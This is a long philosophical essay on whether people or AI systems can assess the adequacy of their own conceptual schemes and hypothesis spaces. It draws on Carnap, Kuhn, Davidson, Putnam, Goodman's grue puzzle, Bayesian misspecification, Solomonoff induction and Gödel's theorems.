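In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) later proposed a different way to assess a scheme. He defines a linguistic framework as a way of speaking about some kind of thing, together with rules for testing what people say. Within the framework of everyday things, someone can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and answer by looking. Philosophers also ask whether the whole world of things is real, which Carnap calls an external question. He holds that it has no true or false answer, because calling something real means placing it within the framework, and the framework can't be placed within itself. People can only decide whether to use the framework, on grounds such as efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity.

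Carnap's examples come from physics. Every measurement of a position gives a rational number, a fraction of whole numbers, so physicists could manage with those alone. They use the real numbers because a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, which is not rational, and geometry without such lengths would be very complicated. Observation has more influence on how many spatial coordinates physicists use. People at séances had claimed to see a ball leave a sealed box. Carnap thought that if anyone confirmed this beyond reasonable doubt, it might be advisable to use four coordinates instead of three. A fourth dimension would give the ball a way out, just as the third dimension lets someone lift a coin out of a circle drawn on a table.

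Carnap replaces the comparison between a framework and the world, which nobody can make, with the question of whether the framework would be fruitful. He says this is a factual question, though the answer is a matter of degree. A computer could also answer such questions. It could describe a year of traffic using two lists of categories and measure which list gave better forecasts for the same amount of computing. But someone must first think of the second list, and what counts as fruitful depends on what the framework is for. A radar warning system that ignores the moon is simpler than one that includes it, but it works as well only until the moon rises in front of the radar.

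The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that a sharp line separates adopting a language from accepting a claim in it. Most philosophers came to think that he had refuted Carnap, but Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. If Quine was right, revising a scheme is a far-reaching case of revising one's beliefs, which should encourage people who think machines can revise their schemes. Revising a scheme would still be harder than correcting a single belief within it. A drug-dosing program can correct a patient's weight by storing a new number, but it needs a new variable to allow for drug interactions.

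### Kuhn's anomalies

The historian Thomas Kuhn described how scientists give up a framework. Most of the time they take it for granted and treat anomalies, his term for observations that don't fit, as puzzles to solve within it. They start looking for a replacement when important anomalies have gone unsolved for a long time, and they keep the old framework until they have a new one.

Scientists have good reason to be this patient, as the history of two planets illustrates. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also turning faster than the theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers again supposed that there was an unseen planet,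 which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the difference without adding a planet. Astronomers could explain Uranus's motion by adding a new claim within Newton's scheme, but they needed a new scheme to explain Mercury's. Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the size of the discrepancy or the care with which astronomers had measured it.

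Kuhn also called successive theories incommensurable. He thought that words such as "force" and "mass" attach to nature differently after a scientific revolution, and that scientists have no neutral vocabulary for comparing the old theory with the new one. If he was right, scientists cannot straightforwardly compare one scheme even with another.

### Davidson against the idea of a scheme

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson replied that nobody can make sense of schemes that different. He pointed out that Kuhn brilliantly uses the language people speak after a scientific revolution to explain what science was like before it.

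Davidson identifies schemes with languages, so two people have different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. He agrees that nobody can temporarily shed their own scheme to compare it with another. He then asks what would make something a scheme if we could not translate it. One answer is that a scheme organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and it would make no sense to tell someone to organise only the closet itself. Likewise, to say that a foreign language arranges things differently, we must already have picked out those things in our own language. The other answer is that a scheme fits experience. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he thinks we have no grasp of truth in a language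 apart from translating it into one we know.

Davidson illustrates milder differences with two kinds of sailing boat. If a ketch goes by and your companion says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can only decide which by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson concludes that no general principle settles whether a disagreement lies in people's beliefs or in their concepts.

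If Davidson is right, the original difficulty rests on the mistaken assumption that there is an undescribed world to compare a scheme with. On his view, boats, planets and other familiar things make what we say true or false. Schemes can still be inadequate. Davidson accepts that one language may have words that nothing in another language matches, and says we can identify such gaps as long as the two languages share enough of the rest. The engineers who found the cause of the Thule alarm, for example, described in English what the computer had no terms for. Davidson's argument rules out only a scheme so foreign that nobody could say how it differs from ours.

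The argument does make diagnosis harder. Suppose an image classifier labels a ketch as a yawl. Its developers can show it more boats to test whether it misjudged this one or learned a category that covers both kinds. But they interpret each new answer by assuming that the classifier gets most other things right. That assumption is less safe with a machine than with someone who grew up speaking their language.

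### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Someone who thinks that a scheme might pass every test and still be wrong about the world must suppose that its words refer to definite things. Hilary Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued that nothing could make them do so. (He had earlier proved that every computable method of learning misses some computable pattern, which is a separate argument.)

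A world with three things in it shows the basic trick. It contains a cat, a dog and a mat, and the cat is on the mat. Now shift what every word refers to:

| Word | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the dog |
| "dog" | the dog | the mat |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the dog to the cat |

On the shifted reading, "the cat is on the mat" is about the dog and the cat, and the new "is on" relates only that pair, so the sentence is still true. "The dog is on the mat" is now about the mat and the cat, so it is still false. Every sentence keeps its truth value because all the words have shifted together, so nobody could tell which reading is correct from a list of true sentences, however long. The philosopher Tim Button explains in *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, on PhilPapers, that the same shift can be applied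 to everything in the world, and could make "cat" refer to cherries.

Putnam begins with a theory that might be false, and argues that it has to come out true:

1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent and complete, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish. Leave open only whether it is true.
2. Assume that the world has infinitely many pieces, and that the theory says there are infinitely many things.
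3. By a standard theorem of logic, such a theory has models of every infinite size. A model is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. Choose one with exactly as many members as the world has pieces.
4. Pair each member of the model with one piece of the world, and let the theory's words refer to the pieces paired in this way.
5. On this reading the theory is true of the world. It also fits every observation, since "there is a cow in front of me" comes out true when observers seem to see a cow.
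6. Anyone who says the theory might still be false must reply that this is not the intended reading. But the reading meets every test of observation and theory, and Putnam sees nothing else that could make a different reading the intended one.

He concludes that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false.

Many philosophers reply that causes settle what words refer to. Cats, unlike cherries, regularly cause people to say "cat". Putnam answers that the reference of "causes" is just as puzzling, so a critic can reinterpret that word along with the others. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks this answer misunderstands the proposal, which is that words have to stand in the right causal relation to things, whether or not anyone writes that down. If we added the sentence "words refer to what causes them" to our theory, Putnam could reinterpret the sentence, but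 that would not change the causal relation. Similarly, a photograph shows a particular cat because light from that cat reached the film, and rewriting the caption does not change which cat it was. Lewis grants that a challenger can keep asking how the words of each new answer get their reference, and that the person answering cannot win a debate under those rules, but he says the answer could still be true.

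Lewis preferred another solution, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, such as putting together the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. But a few groupings follow real similarities in nature, and Lewis holds that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. This counts against the shifted readings, which need relations like the new "is on", whose only merit is that it makes the sentences true. Naturalness has degrees. The most natural properties are those of basic physics, such as mass and charge, and long chains of definition connect cats and pencils to them. Putnam called the idea "spooky", and Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover exactly such properties.

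Lewis also noticed that the proof does not use the assumption that the theory is ideal. The same method can make almost any consistent theory come out true, provided the world has enough things in it. If the argument worked, a consistent theory could be wrong only about how many things there are. This is a good reason to reject the argument, even for those who doubt Lewis's account of natural properties.

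Even if the argument were sound, it would make little difference to AI, because it concerns theories that pass every possible test, and the schemes of actual systems fail tests all the time. A logician could reinterpret "missile" so that the Thule computer's reports were true, but the reports would still have failed an ordinary test, since no missile landed.

Putnam's second argument does set a limit on what anyone can assess. He imagines a world that is a single straight line. One account of this world includes both points and segments. Another includes only segments and treats "point" as shorthand for a set of ever shorter segments closing in on a place. A third includes only segments whose end points are rational numbers. Someone could number all of these segments 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for the objects in the other two accounts. The accounts differ on what objects there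 are, and even on how many, yet each can express what the others express. Here the best anyone can do is ask which is most convenient, as Carnap suggested. The Thule computer's missing category for the moon is different, because no combination of the computer's terms could have stood in for it.

### Grue

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman causes more trouble in practice because it concerns predictions. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If gem dealers have examined a thousand emeralds so far and all of them were green, then all of them were also grue.

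Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, and H the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Each predicts with certainty that the thousand stones will look green, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(G given data) / P(H given data) = P(G) / P(H) × 1/1

The thousand observations do not change the ratio. Someone who began by thinking G a million times more likely than H has no reason to change that opinion, and neither does someone who began with the opposite one. But G predicts that the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be green, and H predicts that it will be blue.

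A count of words or symbols favours whichever vocabulary the person counting started with. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" to us because its definition mentions no date. Goodman imagines people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things otherwise. They would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so our word would seem to them to be the one with a date in it.

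Goodman's own solution was that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" that way. Lewis counts green things as a more natural class than grue ones. Both suggestions favour "green", but not because of anything observed in the emeralds. A person's preference for "green" comes from evolution, upbringing and experience of other things, while a neural network's comes from its design, training procedure and the rest of its data. Waiting until 2030 will rule out this version of "grue", but another version exists for every later date, so at any moment countless rival categories fit everything anyone has seen.

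Success in practice cannot be a complete test of a scheme. Krzanowski and Polak (2022), in *The meta-ontology of AI systems with human-level intelligence*, propose that the ontology of such a system should be based on reality rather than existing theories, and verified by operational success. Success does test a scheme, since a system can fail in the world. But on the last day of 2029, a robot that sorted stones into grue and bleen would have the same record as one that sorted them into green and blue.

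### The parity argument

These arguments undercut one common reason for doubting that an AI system can assess its own scheme, which is that the system never gets outside its own representations. The reply runs as follows:

1. To compare a scheme with the world from outside, a thinker would have to grasp the world without using any scheme.
2. No thinker can do this, whether human or machine.
3. People nevertheless sometimes discover that their schemes are inadequate, as physicists did with Euclid's geometry.
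4. So discovering that a scheme is inadequate does not require an outside view.
5. So the fact that machines lack an outside view does not show that they cannot make such discoveries.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A critic could object that physicists only exchanged one scheme for another, and never learned that either was inadequate to the world. But if so, nobody has ever found a scheme inadequate to the world, and the critic can't cite this as something humans have done that machines cannot.

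Johannes Jaeger claims that an algorithm's model of the world is its world. If he means that an algorithm can describe things only in its own terms, the claim also applies to him, because he too can describe things only in his own terms.

Ross reports Smith's view that an autonomous system must be able to construct and reconstruct its own ontology, which might count against a machine whose scheme was built by people. A designer who gives a system a ready-made list of objects may assume that the system uses its internal states to represent those objects, when only the designer reads them that way. Ross also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who points out that no human works out an ontology from scratch, because natural selection and culture supply a rich one. Ross rightly says that this does not answer Smith, who was not asking machines to resemble animals, but it does show that a thinker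 can inherit a scheme and still assess it.

The parity argument is no evidence that any machine can assess its own representational scheme. A pocket calculator has no outside view either, and it will never discover anything about the limits of arithmetic.

### What assessment can still mean

If nobody can compare a scheme with the world itself, assessing a scheme must mean something more modest. People assess schemes in several ways, each of which can go wrong.

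Predictions and actions can fail because a scheme influences what a thinker expects but does not control what happens. A robot that treats every object as rigid, for example, will sometimes crush a rubber wheel. A single failure does not establish the cause, as with Uranus and Mercury. Failures are more informative when they persist after the thinker has tried the repairs the scheme allows, and when they cluster around things the scheme treats as alike. If the robot's grip fails on rubber wheels and foam blocks but never on steel ones, its single category of objects probably omits a difference that matters.

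A thinker can also check its own claims for conflicts, like those that ring Neurath's bell. This requires no new contact with the world, so a computer can do it at any time and with little computation. The check reveals only faults that produce a conflict.

People who use a different scheme can point out what a given scheme leaves out. A cyclist who complains to the city about a light that never changes has a category, "bicycle", that the traffic controller lacks. The cyclist can't view the whole world from outside every scheme, but can describe both the bicycle and the detector that missed it. As Davidson argued, such criticism depends on shared ground, since the city's engineers must already understand most of what the cyclist says. An AI system that can use language can in principle receive this criticism. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot, so its developers have to receive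 it instead.

The last of the four tasks, treating every scheme as answerable to the world, then means continuing to respond to these signs rather than dismissing every misfit as noise.

A sceptic about AI therefore has to name something that people have and machines lack, and show that assessing a scheme depends on it. The usual candidates are a body and something at stake. Either might be necessary, but the sceptic has to explain why. For example, someone who says that a physical body is necessary must explain why a robot can learn from a failed grip that its categories are wrong, while a program cannot learn the same from a failed forecast. A more cautious sceptic can avoid having to explain this by claiming only that existing systems do not respond to signs that their categories are wrong. That claim needs evidence about how those systems behave, and a new system could make it false.

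## What a learner can detect about the limits of its own hypotheses

A learner that follows Bayes' rule divides its credence among the hypotheses it already has, which make up its hypothesis space. If the truth is not among them, the learner is misspecified. Statisticians and logicians have worked out what a learner can find out about its own misspecification, and most of their results hold for any person or program that follows a given method.

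### Updating on a fixed list

A Bayesian learner updates on new evidence by multiplying its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen is careful, so each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection, and that it is careless, so each has a 20 percent chance. All five strips turn positive.

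The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it is careless. If the inspector began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now think carelessness 3.2 million times as likely. But five infected dishes in a row would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she considers a third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated and would turn positive whatever they touched.

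Bayes' rule cannot lead a learner to a hypothesis outside its hypothesis space, because that hypothesis has a credence of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that for a Bayesian learner the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known".

Updating also compares hypotheses only with each other. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, points out that a learner with only one hypothesis ends up certain of it, however badly it fits the evidence, unless the evidence is impossible under it. It also quotes the statistician I. J. Good's warning that if the only hypothesis that seems to explain the facts was very improbable to begin with, that is evidence that someone has overlooked an alternative. The inspector can act on this warning, but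 doing so is not part of applying Bayes' rule.

### A confident learner that is wrong

Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown probability p of landing heads, and that each toss is independent of the others. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then sees 100 tosses that alternate between heads and tails.

After 100 alternating tosses, 50 heads and 50 tails, the learner's credence in each bias is proportional to p⁵⁰(1 − p)⁵⁰. This curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/103), or about 0.05, so the learner is about 95 percent sure that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, although anyone who looked at the sequence would expect heads. More data makes the learner more confident about the bias but doesn't improve its predictions. After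 10,000 alternating tosses, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and the prediction is still 0.5.

The learner has made no mistake in applying Bayes' rule. Every claim it can make about the coin is a claim about the bias, and no bias makes alternation likely, so the fault is in its representational scheme. Gelman and Shalizi describe what happens to misspecified learners in general. After n observations, credence in a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

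(prior credence in θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) measures how much worse θ predicts each observation, on average, than the true source of the data would, and d* is the lowest d(θ) in the hypothesis space. The result depends only on d(θ) − d*, so a learner whose hypotheses all fit badly can become as confident as one whose hypotheses include the truth. If two hypotheses tie for the best fit, the learner may alternate between them forever.

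Suppose the learner had initially given just one billionth of its credence to the hypothesis that the coin has an unknown probability of switching from one result to the other, with every value of that probability equally likely. The probability of the 100 results is 1 in 200 under this hypothesis and about 1 in 10³¹ under independent tosses, so the learner would have ended up favouring the switching hypothesis by more than 10¹⁹ to 1.

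### Checking a model against its own predictions

A statistician can catch the coin learner's error without having a better hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi recommend the posterior predictive check, which they credit to George Box and Donald Rubin, among others. The statistician picks a bias at random according to the learner's final credences, simulates 100 tosses with it, and repeats this thousands of times. If the learner's model is right, the real data should look like a typical simulation.

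To compare them, the statistician needs a test statistic, a number calculated from each sequence. One choice is the number of runs, where a run is an unbroken stretch of the same result. The first toss starts a run, and with a fair coin each of the other 99 has a 50% chance of starting another. The expected number of runs is therefore 1 + 99/2, or about 51, with a standard deviation of about 5. The simulated biases vary slightly around 0.5, which hardly changes these figures. The real sequence has 100 runs, nearly ten standard deviations more than expected.

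A fair coin produces every sequence of 100 tosses with the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The alternating sequence is therefore as improbable as any irregular one, and its improbability alone would not have exposed the error. The statistician has to choose a statistic that distinguishes the alternating sequence from irregular ones. The number of heads, for example, would not reveal the error, because the alternating sequence has 50, exactly what the learner expects.

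A learner that keeps only the data that are relevant under its scheme may be unable to test the scheme later. If coin tosses are independent, their order carries no information about the bias, so an efficient program might store only the numbers of heads and tails. It could then never count the runs to check whether the tosses are independent.

Gelman and Shalizi used such checks when studying American voting. They first assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state, while allowing some states to be more Republican overall. Graphs of survey results against the model's predictions showed a poor fit, so they let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, especially for ethnic groups, and they expanded it again. They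 never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. They used the checks to find where each model failed, but had to come up with the next model themselves.

A program could do some of this work by trying a long list of statistics or by running the data through a file compressor, which would find the alternation at once. If it tries a thousand statistics, about ten will fall outside their 99 percent ranges even if the model is correct, so it must ignore small discrepancies, but one of ten standard deviations would still stand out.

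Some faults in a learner's hypotheses escape every test it can feasibly run. A pseudo-random generator is a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a learner believes it is observing a fair coin, but the "tosses" come from a well-designed generator with a 256-bit seed. The share of heads, the lengths of runs and more elaborate patterns will all match those of a fair coin, yet anyone with the program and the seed could predict every toss. Trying every seed would expose the generator, but there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. Nobody has proved that a quick test is impossible, but the learner would have to find one before it could use it.

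In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined a universal test that covers every test of randomness a program can carry out. An infinite pseudo-random sequence would eventually fail it. But nobody can calculate in general how long that would take, so a sequence that has passed so far may still fail later.

### Making room for unlisted hypotheses

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that learners include a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the listed hypotheses is. This lets a learner allow for the possibility that its list is incomplete. But to update its credence in the catch-all, it needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose the food inspector starts with 1 percent credence in "something else" and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens. After five positive strips, her credence in "something else" rises to 98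 percent if that hypothesis makes the result certain, but falls below 0.1 percent if it gives the result a probability of 1 in 100,000. She has no way to choose between these figures, because "something else" includes contaminated strips, a malicious waiter and countless other possibilities. Gelman and Shalizi argue for a similar reason that adding a catch-all is not a minor technical fix.

Shimony suggested leaving the catch-all without a number, and in one version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's development of this idea, its probability is a symbol with no definite value. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the learner takes credence for it from the catch-all and leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged. If the inspector gives 1 percent to the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated, the five results she already has raise it to 98 percent. A careless kitchen with good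 strips remains 3.2 million times more likely than a careful kitchen with good strips. But results from contaminated strips would be no evidence about the kitchen, so her overall credence that it is careless falls from near certainty to about 51 percent. More positive strips could never have lowered that credence while she had only two hypotheses.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that a learner using this method may never settle on the truth, even when the true hypothesis is on its list. Someone can always invent a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far, and if people keep proposing false ones, each may gain credence from the old evidence before it fails. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that came in before anyone proposed it. The inspector could then no longer count her five strips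 in favour of contamination, but she could test the idea by dipping a sixth in clean water. The remedy is a bigger drawback where new evidence is hard to get. General relativity, for example, would have received no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have studied the same problem for decisions, which they call growing awareness. Their 2013 theory covers people who discover new acts, consequences or states of the world, and it too preserves the ratios between old probabilities. Suppose a cook thinks that an egg is good with probability 0.9 and rotten with probability 0.1, then realises that it may be hard-boiled and gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities become 0.81 and 0.09, still in a ratio of nine to one. The rule lets the cook revise the old probabilities instead of starting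 again, but it does not help the cook discover the new possibility.

In all these methods, the new hypothesis has to come from somewhere else. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) therefore concludes that updating alone is not enough to acquire a new representation, but that a larger system that includes updating might construct one. For instance, a program could combine a Bayesian learner with a component that writes new hypotheses, and no theorem about updating rules that out.

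A learner can also stop assuming that any of its models is true. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) calls this the M-open setting, where M stands for the set of models. The learner looks for the model that predicts best, rather than the one that is probably true. It can score each model by adding up how improbable, in bits, the model made each result given the earlier ones. A lower total is better. On the 100 alternating tosses, the independent model scores 103 bits and the switching model fewer than 8. This lets a learner choose sensibly among models it believes to be false. But if its models differ only in the coin's bias, it will pick the best bias and may still predict badly.

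Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI safety, lets a learner use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. It builds on the older idea of representing a belief by a set of probability distributions. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi named such sets credal sets. Suppose a learner knows that the odd-numbered tosses come from a fair coin, but knows nothing about the even-numbered ones. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the odd tosses are fair. The learner values each option by the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives, and chooses the option with the highest value. A bet that pays 10 if the first toss is heads is worth 5. A bet that pays 12 if the second toss is heads is worth nothing, because the set includes a distribution in which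 that toss is certain to land tails. A Bayesian who gave both tosses even odds would value the second bet at 6 and prefer it.

The infra-Bayesian learner also keeps track of payoffs from possibilities that it has since ruled out. Each member of its set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, and values a payoff f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some outcomes, the learner removes them from μ and adds the value they would have contributed to b. Without this record, a plan that looked best beforehand could look worse once the learner started to carry it out.

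*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. Its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was lower than that of standard agents. Since the agent is designed to optimise the worst case, this mainly shows that the method can be implemented. When each set has a single member, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

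The guarantee depends on the truth lying inside the set, and someone still has to choose the sets the learner can use. But a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. This is an advantage for an agent embedded in a world too large for it to model, like the agents in Lewandowski and colleagues' work.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

It would be simpler to give the learner every hypothesis from the start. In 1963 Putnam proved that this is impossible for a program, even if the only hypotheses that matter are patterns that a program could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any program that reads a sequence of heads and tails and outputs a probability for each possible next result. Then build a sequence to defeat it:

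1. Run the program on the sequence so far.
2. If it gives heads a probability above 0.5, make the next result tails. Otherwise make it heads.
3. Add this result to the sequence and repeat.

The program never gives a probability above 0.5 to what happens next, so it never learns the pattern. Yet the sequence is computable, because anyone with a copy of the program can generate it by following these steps. A second program that did so would predict every result.

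The coin learner illustrates the proof. After n tosses with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Putnam's construction makes the next result tails if this probability is above 1/2, and heads otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first result is heads. It then rises to 2/3, so the second is tails, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces an alternating sequence. Adding a hypothesis about switching would let the learner predict this sequence, but the improved learner is also a program, and the same steps would build another sequence to defeat it.

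The argument also applies to a learner with a monitor that replaces hypotheses when they fail. Together they still form a program that predicts from past results, so some sequence defeats them. The program might well detect that it was predicting badly. But if it does no better than chance, it cannot always distinguish a pattern it has missed from the tosses of a fair coin, which nobody can predict better than chance.

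Putnam was criticizing Carnap's attempt to define a single correct way to learn from evidence. One of his examples, put in terms of coin tosses, was a law under which heads come up on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. He held that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law if it were true, so an adequate theory of learning had to allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously, and that he needed to consider only laws in which each result depends on a fixed number of the results just before it. Those include a law under which heads and tails alternate, but not the prime-number law. Restricting the laws in this way avoids the proof, but only by assuming in advance what the world is like.

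### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs. A simple version gives every computable probability distribution over sequences a positive weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If a distribution starts with weight w, the average's total loss exceeds that distribution's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is 1/1,024, the average loses at most 10 extra bits, however long the sequence. So if any of these distributions predicts well, the average does too.

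*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that starting with a list of every reasonable hypothesis formally solves the problem of new hypotheses. When a scientist thinks of a new theory, it receives the weight it already had on the list, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions.

Putnam's proof implies that the average cannot be computed. If it could, someone could build a computable sequence on which it fails, but it succeeds on every computable sequence. The obstacle is making the list, because some programs run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify and exclude all of them.

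Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, put Solomonoff's idea on a rigorous footing by keeping such programs on the list. For each sequence, this version can calculate a series of estimates that rise towards its probability and never overshoot. A weighted average of everything on this larger list also has this property, so it belongs on the list itself and seems to escape Putnam's proof. But to predict the next result, the learner must divide one probability by another:

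P(next is heads) = P(sequence so far, then heads) / P(sequence so far)

Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg proves that these predictions lack the property that the probabilities have. They can be approximated only by estimates that eventually settle on the right value, and the learner may never know how close its current estimate is.

Anyone who uses the method therefore has to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the user has no procedure to follow. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also reports that no computable approximation matches the long-run behavior of Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Approximations can still be useful without being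 universal.

Even the uncomputable version assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not be subject to statisticians' computational restrictions. The uncomputable version also takes the data as given. If its only input were the traffic light's metal detector, it could learn every pattern in the readings and still miss the waiting cyclists.

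### Belot's charge of arrogance

Bayesians often answer critics by citing theorems showing that open-minded learners will almost certainly reach the truth in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, treats these theorems as an objection to Bayesianism, because they require a learner to be certain that it will succeed even at tasks where failure is typical.

In one of Belot's examples, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually repeats the same block forever. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further digits would bring its credence in repetition to at least one half and others would bring it below one half. It is therefore possible to construct a sequence that raises the learner's credence to at least one half, then lowers it below one half,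 and so on forever, so that the learner never makes up its mind. Belot proves that, in a standard topological sense, all but a negligible set of sequences have this effect, even though the learner assigns probability zero to encountering one.

Non-Bayesian methods also fail on such sequences, but their users can admit that they might. A Bayesian learner can admit ignorance only where its hypotheses allow for it. For example, it will accept that it cannot learn from tosses whether a coin is a nickel or a dime, because its hypotheses about the two predict the same tosses. But the learner that saw alternating tosses was certain beforehand that it would converge on the coin's true bias, because it was certain that the coin had one.

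In reply, Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, notes that the theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule, and they may doubt that they will converge on the truth. The reply works, but it gives up the guarantee that made the theorems reassuring. One could also object that nobody ever sees an infinite sequence, and certainty about the infinite long run does not imply confidence about the next thousand digits.

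An AI system's own probabilities cannot measure the risk that its whole hypothesis space is wrong, because the system calculates them on the assumption that the space is right. A developer has to estimate that risk in another way, such as by counting how often similar models have failed.

### Why Gödel's theorems do not settle the question

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then there is some sentence of arithmetic it can neither prove nor refute. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. People sometimes take these theorems to show that a machine cannot recognise its own limits.

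Gödel's theorems concern claims that a system can express but cannot prove. Scheme inadequacy concerns things the system cannot express, such as the moon for the computer at Thule, which had no term for it. The theorems are also about proof, and a learner can find that its scheme is failing without one. The runs test, for example, gave evidence short of proof that the coin learner's model was wrong. Even a proof that a system is consistent would not show that its categories fit the world.

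The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can recognise the truth of Gödel's undecided sentence, and so cannot be machines. But its truth depends on the system being consistent, and a machine can also prove that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. To drop that condition, people would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent, which they have not proved.

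Gödel's work bears on learning in other ways. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam based his original proof on Gödel's. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg uses incompleteness to show that mathematicians can prove only a limited amount about very powerful prediction algorithms. This limits what people, as well as machines themselves, can establish about machines. Another result describes a learning problem whose solvability does not follow from the usual axioms of mathematics. *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, a mathematician's blog post, warns against confusing this result with Gödel's theorem, since it depends on a separate question about the sizes of infinite sets.

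### Whether these limits separate machines from people

Putnam thought that human scientists could escape his proof by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the evidence and moving to the next when it fails. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists using this method will eventually accept it and keep it.

The weakness of this idea lies in where the proposals come from. Building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, Sterkenburg points out in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that if a program produces the proposals, the whole method is a program and Putnam's proof applies to it. If scientists produce them, the method escapes the proof only if human creativity does something that no program could do. Sterkenburg asks how anyone would know this. Observing scientists could not settle it, because whatever finite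 record of proposals they left, some program could produce the same one. And if scientists may use an outside source of hypotheses, a Bayesian program may use the same source.

Putnam's proof gives no reason to think that people can do something machines cannot. If human thought is computable, the proof applies to people as well. Anyone who claims it is not computable needs a separate argument. The proof is also limited to learners that predict from a single stream of data. A scientist can ask a colleague for ideas or build a new instrument, and an AI system that can communicate and use tools is not confined to one stream either.

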